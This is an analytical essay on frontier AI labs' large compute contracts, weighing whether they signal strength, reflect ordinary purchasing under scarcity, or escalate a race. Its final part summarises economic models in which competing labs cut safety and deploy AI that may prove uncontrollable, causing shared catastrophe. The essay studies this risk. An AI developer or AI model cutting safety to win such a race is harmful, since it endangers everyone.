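Anthropic has since signed enormous contracts too, and its commitments now nearly match OpenAI's. Both labs may be strong, but an investor choosing between them can't learn much from such similar totals.

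### Suppliers

A chip or power company that expands for a customer who then fails is left with a plant it can't fill, so it wants evidence that demand will last before it builds. If a lab's contracts persuade enough suppliers that demand is coming, they build, and the lab gets the capacity it said it would need. The technology analyst Benedict Evans describes something like this in *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026), where he says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is "trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy".

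Small suppliers do plan large expansions because of a single contract. TensorWave, a cloud company that specializes in AMD's chips, had 35 megawatts of capacity in November 2026, when it announced that OpenAI had booked 457 megawatts for six years. TensorWave says it will operate more than 450 megawatts by early 2028, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026). This is still only a plan, and the first capacity is due in 2027.

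TensorWave's plan also doesn't require signalling, because a supplier will expand for any customer who signs a large enough order and can pay. A signal would have to influence companies outside the deal, such as a turbine maker that builds a new factory because it has seen what OpenAI promised someone else.

The chipmaker AMD hoped for a similar effect, but with OpenAI vouching for AMD. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to a plan for 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips, and AMD gave it a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) calls the warrant a "material inducement" for OpenAI to sign.

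OpenAI earns the shares in stages. The first batch vests when AMD has delivered one gigawatt of chips, and the whole warrant vests only if OpenAI or its partners buy all six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of them $600, and each batch has further technical and commercial conditions. The deadline for meeting all the conditions is October 2030. Scott (2026), in *AMD (NASDAQ*, calculated that at AMD's closing price on November 23, 2026, the full warrant would give OpenAI about $72.6 billion of stock for $1.6 million.

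OpenAI is bound to buy only the first of six gigawatts from AMD. If it stops there, it gives up the AMD shares it would have earned on the other five. This is an unusual way to commit a buyer, because the supplier offers a large reward for continuing instead of a penalty for stopping. The incentive depends on AMD's share price, so it could weaken just when demand for AI chips falls and OpenAI would most like to stop.

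A reward like this, such as a warrant that pays out only on success, is worth more to strong labs, but a large enough one attracts weak labs too. In the earlier example, a lab loses 100 if it fails. If the supplier also promises a bonus of 40 for success, the strong lab, which succeeds nine times in ten, expects to get 36 from it, while the weak lab expects 16. The weak lab would still lose 14 by signing, so the contract still separates the two. With a bonus above 75, the weak lab would sign as well.

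Investors bid AMD's shares up by as much as 37% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Quartz. AMD's executives said they expected more than $100 billion of new revenue over four years from OpenAI and other customers, because of what RTÉ described as the deal's "ripple effect".

Other buyers followed OpenAI. Four months later Meta agreed to its own 6-gigawatt deal, and in July 2026 Anthropic agreed to take 2 gigawatts (Lilly, 2026, *AMD And Anthropic Strike Huge 2-Gigawatt MI450 Chip Deal*). These deals are weaker evidence than they seem that OpenAI's order reassured other labs about AMD's chips, because AMD gave Meta a warrant for another 160 million shares and may invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. AMD shouldn't have had to offer this much if OpenAI's example had been so persuasive. According to Tom's Hardware, a Bank of America analyst asked AMD's chief executive,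 Lisa Su, why the company was giving away equity if demand was so strong. She replied that such deals were good for AMD's shareholders.

A simpler explanation for the later orders is that buyers mostly wanted a serious alternative to Nvidia. Bob O'Donnell of Technalysis Research takes this view, though he thinks the incentives helped with some of the sales, according to Colliander (2026), in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*. Colliander also describes similar arrangements at two other chip companies. Cerebras gave OpenAI warrants in return for a $20 billion commitment, and Marvell gave Google the right to buy $12.2 billion of its shares.

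AMD took a $1.1 billion charge for the OpenAI and Meta warrants in the third quarter of 2026, although none of the shares had vested by September 26, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). AMD has published only the last of the share price targets and redacted the detailed vesting schedule, so outsiders lack the most useful information for judging how tightly OpenAI has committed itself.

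### Researchers

The best AI researchers can choose where to work, and many of them need a lot of compute to test their ideas. Mark Zuckerberg appealed to this need when recruiting for Meta's new superintelligence team in 2025. He said that having "the most compute per researcher" was an advantage "not just for doing the work, but for attracting the best people", according to AI News. On Meta's July earnings call, he promised the team "unparalleled compute", according to Fortune (2025).

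Researchers did join Meta, but it is very hard to tell how much its compute influenced them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, reported that a typical offer was $200 million over four years, about 100 times what the recruits' peers earned. Most people would consider an offer that large regardless of the lab's compute. Some of OpenAI's research leaders turned down offers of a billion dollars, so money and compute together weren't enough for them. To measure the effect of compute, we would want to compare how researchers respond to similar pay offers from labs with different amounts of compute, and nobody seems to have done this.

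Even if compute does sway researchers, it may not be acting as a signal. They can use it, so it is a benefit of the job, like a good salary. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (Spence 1981) addresses the same difficulty with education by comparing a world in which schooling only reveals ability with one in which it makes people more productive. In both, people with more schooling produce more and earn more, so the two are hard to tell apart using ordinary data. Doing so would require knowing how productive people would have been with a different amount of schooling.

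A recruit might still learn something from a contract for future years. A researcher can ask how many chips the team has today, but has to take the lab's word for how many it will have in three years. A signed contract makes that promise more believable, although the lab could still use the chips to serve paying customers instead. Meta's pitch to recruits is weak evidence for this, since Meta mostly builds its own data centers. Zuckerberg was promising recruits compute funded by Meta's own spending, and he told The Information that even very high pay was small compared with that spending.

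### Governments

Governments can speed up permits, buy AI services and decide what counts as a national security matter. OpenAI has courted them from the start of its building program, and it announced Stargate in the Oval Office. On May 26, 2026, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress about "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centers, energy and technical staff for the government's own use.

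Lehane (2026) argued that models improve within months while new compute takes much longer to build, so the government has to secure now the capacity it will need later. He compared this to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the US emergency oil stock. As an example, he said that Los Alamos National Laboratory could run OpenAI's o3 model for national security research as soon as it had access to the model, because its Venado supercomputer already existed.

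The reasoning is the same as for a lab's long contracts, but the letter never mentions OpenAI's own contracts. It asks Congress to act but offers no costly proof of OpenAI's quality, so it is lobbying and fits the signalling view only loosely. The letter also can't explain the clearest sign of government interest at the time, the $9 billion the White House had already approved to help spy agencies catch up on AI. Lehane cited that money in arguing for something more lasting.

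If politicians did come to see compute as a strategic reserve, they might be reluctant to let a company that controls a lot of it collapse. An expected rescue would have the same effect as a lower cap on the lab's losses. Signing would be safer for weak labs, so investors would learn even less from the contracts.

### What a large contract could prove

Even if a contract shows that a lab expects to afford a great deal of compute, Evans doubts that this is worth as much as OpenAI suggests. He argues that about half a dozen organizations have models of roughly equal quality and overtake one another every few weeks. The four biggest cloud companies spent about $400 billion on infrastructure in 2025 and planned at least $650 billion for 2026. A lab that matches such spending may get no more than "a seat at the table".

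Evans draws a comparison with TSMC, which has close to a monopoly on the most advanced chips but little power over the businesses that depend on them, because nobody builds an app for TSMC. Likewise, people who use an app don't know or care whose data center it runs on. Windows was different because developers had to write for the system with the most users, and users wanted the system with the most software. Evans sees nothing like that in AI so far, and he thinks a lab without it has to win by doing better work every day.

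OpenAI replies in its memo that a lab can't sell what it has no capacity to run. Anthropic had trouble keeping Claude online in early 2026. Asplund reported in *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* that developers were moving back to OpenAI because heavy demand had slowed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model and led to tighter usage limits. The developers clearly did change their behavior, but they were customers responding to capacity that already existed. OpenAI's advantage doesn't seem to have been decisive, either. By the third quarter Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year, more than double its pace in April.

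A better reply is that remaining a frontier competitor may be worth a lot. Evans himself suggests that AI could develop as airliners and advanced chips did, with each generation costing more until only one or two companies could keep up. In that case, convincing evidence that a lab will survive would be enough for a researcher choosing an employer or a supplier planning a factory, who mainly need to know that the lab will still be competing in five years. An investor who buys in at $852 billion also needs the lab to make very large profits, and a compute contract is poor evidence of that.

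## The case that the contracts are ordinary purchasing under scarcity

OpenAI argues that a lab can't sell what it has no capacity to run. If a lab's sales are growing several-fold a year and its suppliers need years to build, it has to order early, whether or not the orders impress investors or frighten rivals. People who see the contracts as ordinary purchasing think this explains most of what the labs have signed.

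The view that these contracts are ordinary purchasing is hard to test because an optimistic enough demand forecast can justify almost any order. But economists have a standard rule for how much to buy when demand is uncertain, and Anthropic has published enough of its accounts to check its orders roughly against that rule.

### How much to buy before demand is known

The rule is named after a newsvendor, who must choose each morning how many papers to stock. Unsold papers are worthless by evening, and the vendor loses a sale whenever a customer finds the stand empty.

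Suppose the vendor considers stocking one more paper, and p is the chance that the existing stock will already meet demand. With probability p the extra paper goes unsold, and the vendor loses what it cost (the idle cost). With probability 1 − p it sells, and the vendor earns a profit that would otherwise have been lost (the shortage cost). More papers are worth buying until p × idle cost equals (1 − p) × shortage cost, which means:

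p = shortage cost / (shortage cost + idle cost)

Anthropic has told investors that it earns more than $2 of revenue for every dollar it spends on compute, according to Kahn. A dollar of unused compute costs the lab $1. If the lab earns exactly $2 per dollar of compute, a dollar of compute that it needed but didn't buy also costs it $1, because it misses $2 of revenue and saves $1 of spending. In that case p is one half, and the lab buys enough compute to meet its median forecast of demand.

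The answer changes if a shortage or a surplus does further damage. Customers a lab can't serve may leave for good, and a lab with too many unpaid bills may go bankrupt. The last column of the table uses a made-up forecast with median demand of 100 and about a two-in-three chance that demand falls between 50 and 200.

| Situation | Shortage cost | Idle cost | Percentile of demand the lab buys for | Amount bought |
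|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dollars of revenue per dollar of compute | 1 | 1 | 50th | 100 |
| Lost customers triple the shortage cost | 3 | 1 | 75th | 160 |
| Risk of bankruptcy triples the idle cost | 1 | 3 | 25th | 63 |

A lab that mainly fears losing customers therefore buys about two and a half times as much compute as one that mainly fears bankruptcy, even though they have the same forecast and neither is trying to deter anyone.

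The two-dollar figure depends on the period measured. It held in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic spent 48 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue. In the third quarter it spent 58 cents, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which would lower the target to the 42nd percentile. In early 2025 it spent $2.51, according to a calculation from the prospectus in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). A lab that applied the rule to that number would have bought no compute. That would have been a serious mistake, because much of the compute went into models that made money later.

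The figure averages over all of a lab's compute, but the rule depends on the value of the last dollar spent. Compute that serves customers directly earns far more than the average. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.28 billion, or nearly seven dollars of revenue per dollar of cost. Under the rule, that ratio alone would lead the lab to buy for about the 85th percentile.

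A lab can also use spare compute for research. Dario Amodei said in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that a lab chooses its total compute first, and demand then determines how much is left for research. If customers want less than expected, the lab loses money but trains stronger models. If the extra research is worth half of what the compute cost, the cost of idle compute in the example falls to 50 cents, and the lab buys enough to meet the 67th percentile of its demand forecast.

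### A forecast that is wrong by a year

In the same interview, Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute. Amodei had said that AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" were probably one to three years away, and Patel thought anyone who believed this should want as many data centers as possible.

Amodei replied that he was much less sure when the revenue would follow, which might be a year or two after the technology arrived, or conceivably five. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year, after growing tenfold annually. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027. Data centers take a year or two to reserve and build, so Anthropic would have had to order the compute for that revenue almost immediately, and a five-year order would have cost $5 trillion. If revenue then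 reached only $800 billion a year, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

A 20% shortfall ruins the lab in this example only because it spends its entire forecast revenue on compute. If it had ordered $500 billion a year, it could still have paid. But a wrong growth rate can cause a shortfall far larger than 20%. If revenue grew fivefold each year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion, and if the growth came a year late, it would reach $100 billion. Even the $500 billion order would ruin the lab in both cases. A lab that pays its bills from revenue and expects tenfold annual growth can promise suppliers no more than a tenth of its forecast revenue if it is to survive a one-year delay.

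Amodei therefore settled on "hundreds of billions, not trillions". He accepted some risk of turning customers away and some risk of buying too much, and he thought Anthropic's margins and business customers gave it some protection.

The danger shrinks as growth slows. If a lab expects its revenue to double in a year and the growth comes a year late, its revenue is half of what it expected. A lab that has promised half of its forecast revenue to suppliers still has just enough revenue to pay them. An equally cautious lab can therefore commit a larger share of its forecast revenue when growth is slower.

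### Too little compute in 2026

Claude's outages and tighter usage limits in early 2026 came from a lack of capacity. When Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. A customer turned away by one lab could go to the other, so a shortage could cost Anthropic much more than that day's sales.

Demand had risen much faster than spending on compute. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was up 1,300% from a year earlier. In the second quarter, by Parekh's figures, its revenue rose 1,368% and its compute costs rose 300%. Greater efficiency accounts for some of this gap, but a company growing that fast could easily run short of compute.

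Anthropic then rented what it could at short notice, spending $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its compute bill. If this capacity cost more than twice the long-term price, as seems likely from the suppliers' figures, it would have used up all two dollars of revenue in the newsvendor example. Anthropic may have used the capacity mostly to serve customers, where margins are much higher, or accepted a poor return to avoid losing customers.

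Amodei had told Patel that labs lose money when they overestimate demand. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter came partly from underestimating it, which left the company with too little compute reserved at long-term prices. According to Rijo's figures, Anthropic would still have made an operating profit without a separate $2.0 billion charge for matching donations.

High rental prices are the best evidence of scarcity, because few buyers would pay them if they had cheaper options. Usage limits are weaker evidence, because a company with plenty of machines might also cut them to save money. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that a permanent 25% increase in the weekly limits of Claude Code, its programming tool, would replace a temporary 50% increase. This meant a 17% cut from the current level, and Reece (2026) called it "actually bad news". But Anthropic didn't mention a shortage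 of compute in the notice.

Anthropic can't be sure that demand will last, however scarce compute was in 2026. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reports. In June, its customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, but by November Anthropic had promised its suppliers around $900 billion.

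Some of the demand may not have been intentional. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant said one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Demand also depends on how a lab's models compare with its competitors', which no lab signing a ten-year contract can know even for the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to a period when its models performed worse in practice.

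### What Anthropic signed after Amodei's warning

Two months after the interview, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, according to InterCapital. By November its commitments to all suppliers had reached $900.9 billion. Amodei seems to have abandoned his caution almost at once.

But the trillion dollars he had warned about was for a single year, while Anthropic's commitments run until 2045. According to EconoTimes, about half of the total, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030. That averages roughly $106 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue had also grown to nearly seven times its level at the start of the year.

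Anthropic's bill for the first year, the twelve months after September 2026, is $70.7 billion. That is nearly four times its rate of compute spending in the first half of 2026, based on the $8.945 billion reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). On its own, such an increase could suggest that Anthropic was buying compute for more than its customers' needs.

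Revenue forecasts suggest that Anthropic's compute commitments are in line with its likely needs. Cape Fear Advisors projected that Anthropic's revenue over the same twelve months would be $81.7 billion if growth slows and $193.6 billion if it continues at the third quarter's pace. At two dollars of revenue per dollar of compute, Anthropic would need about $41 billion of compute on the slow path and $97 billion on the fast one. The $70.7 billion it has promised is close to the midpoint.

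This is a rough check, since nobody knows how likely either path is and Anthropic can also rent more compute at short notice. Still, the first year's bill is about what a lab would commit to if it followed the newsvendor rule and ignored its rivals' plans.

Anthropic also seems able to pay the bill. Revenue on the slow path would cover it, though with little left for salaries and other expenses. At the end of June, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, well over the whole year's bill. Later years are riskier because revenue of $81.7 billion a year wouldn't cover an average bill of $106 billion, so Anthropic is relying on continued growth.

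Some contract terms also suggest that the buyer wants to keep its options open. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, the lab secures data center space early but delays ordering chips until its needs are "more certain". This makes sense if buildings take the longest to get and chips lose value the fastest. Cape Fear Advisors also found that about $213.8 billion of the commitments either depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, or included termination rights that a party could already use. A lab trying to bind itself, like the buyer in Schelling's example, wouldn't want so many ways out.

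OpenAI hasn't published similar accounts, so outsiders can't check its contracts this way. Its plan for about 30 gigawatts by 2030 is much more ambitious. Amodei told Patel that a gigawatt costs roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so OpenAI would spend $300 billion to $450 billion a year. At two dollars of revenue per dollar of compute, it would need annual revenue of $600 billion to $900 billion. Amodei also said he found it hard to imagine that AI wouldn't bring in trillions of dollars of revenue before 2030. If he's right about the market, even OpenAI's plan could be an ordinary response to expected demand.

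### Telling insurance from strategy

The main objection to the ordinary-purchasing view is that a lab insuring itself against a shortage and a lab trying to deprive its rivals could sign the same contract. Both would order early, in large amounts and for many years, and both could truthfully tell investors that they needed the compute.

Ordinary purchasing could affect a rival in the same way as precommitment. According to Axios, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis warned that Anthropic might have to accept lower-quality compute because OpenAI was locking up the best supply. OpenAI could have caused this just by meeting its own needs.

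Amodei's interview shows that even a cautious buyer's motives are hard to separate. He asked whether a lab would gain much more from $1 trillion of compute a year than from $300 billion. Dwarkesh Patel answered, "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is." Amodei conceded "some gain" but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. So the right amount to buy can depend on what rivals buy, which gives labs a reason to match one another even if none wants to drive the others out.

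An ordinary buyer would sign the same contract even if no rival could see it, so Fudenberg and Tirole's comparison with a secret investment would in principle distinguish ordinary purchasing from precommitment. Outsiders can't observe what a buyer would have signed in secret, but they can look for purchases that make little sense without a strategic motive.

If a lab ordered more compute than it could use under any plausible forecast, that would be one sign of precommitment rather than ordinary purchasing. Anthropic's first-year bill is far too small to meet this test. The test is much less useful for contracts that run into the 2030s, because serious people's forecasts of AI revenue differ by a factor of ten or more.

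Paying a supplier extra to refuse other labs would be stronger evidence of an intent to keep compute from rivals, since a buyer who only wants enough machines has little reason to care who rents the rest. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, among its largest, suggest ordinary purchasing instead. SpaceX could use its 90-day exit and rent the same chips to a competitor, which would be a serious weakness in a contract meant to keep compute from others.

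A contract can't discourage rivals who don't know about it. Anthropic disclosed many of its terms only when it prepared to sell shares to the public, which requires a detailed prospectus. Even then it didn't name the provider of its $5.0 billion of short-term compute. OpenAI, by contrast, announced Stargate at the White House and publicized its Nvidia deal while it was still a letter of intent. A company that just wanted chips could have waited for a binding contract, so OpenAI probably wanted the publicity. But the publicity may have been meant for investors, suppliers or politicians, so it alone doesn't show that OpenAI was trying to make rivals hold back.

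## The case that the contracts speed up a dangerous race

Amodei conceded that a lab might gain something by matching a competitor's enormous order. That possible gain gives every lab a reason to buy more than it would on its own. People who hold the escalation view think this incentive is the main effect of the contracts. On their view, one lab's contract prompts others to sign, the extra compute makes models more capable sooner, and researchers have less time to learn how to control them.

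Economists have modeled how one competitor's spending affects another's and, more recently, races in which a disaster would hurt everybody. The race models cover how fast labs work or how careful they are, but not contracts to buy compute. The escalation view therefore also needs an argument that signing such contracts speeds up AI progress.

### What a lab with no rivals would do

In Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* (capital expenditure, here meaning spending on data centers), David Cahn asks readers to imagine that they control the world's only AI company and know AI will be as transformative as the internet. He thinks they would take their time. They would wait for some revenue, see how well liquid cooling works, build power plants in the right places, and then put their data centers near fiber optic cables. They wouldn't commit to several years of construction at once,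 because data centers have to change as models do.

If that's right, optimism about AI can't fully explain how fast companies are building. Cahn thinks rivalry explains much of the rest. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are defending a cloud market worth about $250 billion, and "every time Microsoft escalates, Amazon is motivated to escalate to keep up". Scarcity makes this worse, since any land, power or labor that one company passes up may go to another.

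The newsvendor example gives a rough idea of how much competition could add to compute orders. A lab whose disappointed customers leave for good buys 160 units, while a sole AI company would buy only about 100 because its customers would have nowhere else to go. Competition can therefore raise orders by about 60% even if no lab is trying to outdo another.

Cahn suggests that overbuilding may be rational for the cloud companies he was writing about, which can survive large write-offs. A lab that pays its suppliers out of fast-growing but uncertain revenue has more reason to hesitate. Cahn also expects the spending to help start-ups by making AI cheaper to use, and he does not call it dangerous.

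### When a commitment provokes and when it deters

In what economists call a contest, each side spends money to improve its chance of winning a prize, and nobody gets the money back. *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) examines what happens when one side can commit its spending in advance. Dixit's capacity model explained when early building keeps a rival out, but in a contest an early commitment can also lead the rival to spend more.

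Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth $100, and each lab's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If one lab spends y and its rival spends x, the first lab's expected profit is 100y/(x + y) − y. It should keep spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when y = √(100x) − x.

| Rival's spending | Lab's best response | Lab's chance of winning |
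|---|---|---|
| 9 | 21 | 70% |
| 16 | 24 | 60% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 64 | 16 | 20% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

A lab that is ahead defends its lead by raising its own spending from 21 to 24 when its rival's spending rises from 9 to 16. But if the rival commits 64, the lab cuts back to 16, because catching up would cost more than it is worth. A commitment therefore leads a stronger competitor to spend more and a weaker one to spend less. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) describes the same pattern in a much broader class of contests.

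Evenly matched labs hardly react to each other. If one goes from 25 to 30, the other's best response only falls from 25 to 24.8. They also gain nothing by committing first, because a lab that moves first would still choose 25. Possajennikov (2008), in *Commitment in Symmetric Contests*, proved that committing first gives no advantage between two equal rivals in a wide range of contests, but that it does help when there are more than two.

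Now suppose one lab values winning at 200, perhaps because it has a larger business to build on the result. If neither lab can commit, this lab spends about 44 and its rival about 22. If this lab can commit first, it spends 100 and the rival gives up. The table compares this case with three others.

| Who commits first | Spending without commitment | Spending with commitment | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
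| One of two equal labs | 25 and 25 | 25 and 25 | Stays at 50 |
| The strong lab, before the weak one | 44 and 22 | 100 and 0 | Rises from 67 to 100 |
| The weak lab, before the strong one | 22 and 44 | 12.5 and 37.5 | Falls from 67 to 50 |
| One of three equal labs | 22 each | 37.5, then 18.75 each | Rises from 67 to 75 |

When the strong lab commits first, deterrence works perfectly, but total spending still rises by half. With three equal labs, the two that didn't commit cut back a little, but by less than the first lab adds. Supporters of the preemption view could call either case a success, but for someone worried about the overall pace of AI, total spending matters more than whether a particular rival held back.

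The case in which the weak lab goes first is a problem for the escalation view. The weak lab commits to a modest amount, the strong lab no longer has to spend as much to stay ahead, and both are better off. The strong lab would prefer this order, since it earns 112.5 by waiting and 100 by going first. Morgan and Várdy cite two earlier papers that found that when competitors can choose when to move, the underdog goes first and the favorite waits. Early contracts could therefore calm a race between two unequal labs.

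AI has more than two serious competitors, though. Dixit found that with many players, any one of them will commit more than it would have spent without commitment, as long as no rival is an odds-on favorite. This fits a market in which several labs keep overtaking one another. People may also overspend in practice. In *Favorites and Underdogs*, Shogren and Baik (1992) ran a laboratory contest of this kind in which the favorites moved first. The favorites spent more than they should have without a first move, and the players together used up significantly more of the prize.

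This argument depends on rivals seeing the commitment. Morgan and Várdy showed that in a two-player contest, even a tiny cost of observing the first player's spending destroys the advantage of going first. The second player can work out what a sensible first player would spend, so it has no reason to check, and the first player therefore has no reason to spend extra to influence it. The result changes if the second player can see how well the spending worked, because that depends partly on luck and can't be predicted, which makes it worth checking. A released model shows what a lab's spending achieved, while a contract shows only what the lab plans to spend, so a strong new model might influence rivals more than a heavily redacted contract. But real labs can't work out each other's plans so precisely, which gives them a reason to study the contracts too.

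Labs can also raise their spending together without reacting to each other. If two equal labs both come to believe the prize is worth 200, each spends 50 instead of 25.

### Why labs might race toward a shared disaster

Critics of the contracts fear that the winner of the AI race could build a system it can't control, with catastrophic results for everyone, whereas the worst outcome of an ordinary contest is wasted money. This danger may seem likely to make labs more careful, since a catastrophe would destroy them too.

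*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) offered an early explanation of why competing AI developers might neglect safety. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster.

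All the teams have the same "enmity", which is 0 if they don't care who succeeds and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 1 and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety makes a team more likely to win, but also makes its AI more dangerous if it wins. These effects balance when safety equals 1 divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity. Two teams with an enmity of 1 choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. If two teams have an enmity of one half, they take every precaution.

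In this example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader that sees a close competitor cuts safety to stay ahead. Public compute contracts might have the same effect if they show labs how close the race is.

Tan (2026) goes further in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that the size of the disaster doesn't restrain the competitors at all. In the model, two players each choose when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work humans can. The first to deploy gets nearly the whole prize, but if the AI turns out to be unsafe, both suffer the same loss.

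Suppose the AI is safe with probability 80%, deploying it costs 8, and each player would lose 100 in a disaster. If the prize is worth 20, a player who deploys has an 80% chance of winning 20 and a 20% chance of losing 100. After subtracting the deployment cost, its expected loss is 12. If its rival deploys instead, its expected loss is 20. The player would therefore rather deploy than let its rival do so, even though both would be better off if neither did.

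The players race whenever the prize is above 10, but deploying is worthwhile in itself only when the prize is above 35. Tan calls the range from 10 to 35 the "suicide region". If the disaster caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the lower limit would stay at 10, because a player faces the same expected loss whether it leads or follows. The upper limit would rise to 260, so a worse disaster widens the range in which the players race against their own interests.

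A compute contract could make this worse. If a player already owes the 8 under a minimum-spend contract, waiting no longer saves that money, so any positive prize is enough to start the race. Sharing the prize reduces the incentive to race, and in this example the suicide region disappears if the loser gets about 42%. Tan also proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that waiting does not reduce the danger, because the rival will deploy anyway. If one player's waiting led the other to wait too, the size of the disaster would matter a great deal. Tan acknowledges that in another model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, cooperation is stable before a race begins if the expected damage exceeds the advantage of going first.

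### When danger makes labs slow down

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies what happens when rivals can respond to each other's restraint. In its model, two firms improve their technology until each decides to stop for good. Pushing the frontier forward risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither races past the point at which it would stop if it expected its rival to stop immediately. That point can still be far beyond where they would stop without competition. In one of the paper's examples, it comes after about 1.0 units of time if the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, and after about 3.5 units if the better technology wins a moderately larger share. If each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a long enough delay, neither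 wants to stop first, because its rival would keep gaining on it in the meantime. Both may then race until a disaster happens.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. A firm is "pacing" if it advances no faster than safety research does.

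Suppose safety advances at half of the firms' top speed. One unit of progress raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1. If both race, each gains 0.5 in profit growth over what it would have if both paced. If the rival is going to race anyway, a firm that paces gives up 1.0. The outcome depends on how these gains compare with the rate of disaster, averaged in a suitable way over the race:

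- Below 0.5, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, and lasting restraint is impossible.
- Between 0.5 and 1.0, each firm paces if it expects the other to pace and races if it expects the other to race.
- Above 1.0, restraint is stable, and racing forever is not.

Greater danger therefore encourages restraint in this model, contrary to Tan's result. The main difference is that these firms can see and respond to each other's choices, whereas Tan's players decide only once whether to deploy. Faster safety research also encourages restraint, because a firm then gives up less by pacing.

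A compute contract could do the most harm in the middle range, where both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm has no reason to hold back if it is convinced that its rival will race regardless. A lab that binds itself to rapid scaling could convince its rival of this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related argument that racing isn't in a competitor's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race.

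### How much faster a race might be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the problem. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its compute to use for making models more capable, devotes 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a disaster at any lab destroys all three businesses.

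Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so in the main version of the model an extra month of delay reduces the total hazard, which is the monthly risk of disaster added up over the whole period. Gan calculates how large this reduction must be for a lab to accept the delay. If all three labs follow a common rule, they accept another month when it cuts the total hazard by at least 0.0025, which offsets the loss from receiving their profits later. A lab choosing alone counts only the third of the hazard that falls on itself, so it needs a reduction three times as large, or 0.0075. It would also lose ground in the contest, which adds another 0.075 and raises the required reduction to about 0.083.

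| | Hazard reduction needed for a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that labs would spend half of their compute on research. The model therefore estimates what labs could gain by coordinating if they race this hard, but it isn't evidence that real labs do.

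The gain is much smaller if the starting risk is lower. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a shared rule reduces it to about 4%. The rule in the table is also close to a ban on capability research, partly because the labs in the model earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff. A rule limited to delaying the finish by at most a year would leave 7.7% of compute for research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

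One lab can't slow the race much by itself. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. By analogy, a single lab that refused to sign large compute contracts might slow the others only a little.

### From contracted capacity to faster progress

The labs in these models choose how carefully to work, when to deploy, how fast to advance, or how much compute to spend on research, but not how much compute to buy. Gan assumes that every lab's compute doubles every six months regardless of what the lab does. Proponents of the escalation view have to show that a signed contract leads to more compute, that labs use this compute to build stronger models, and that those models arrive sooner as a result.

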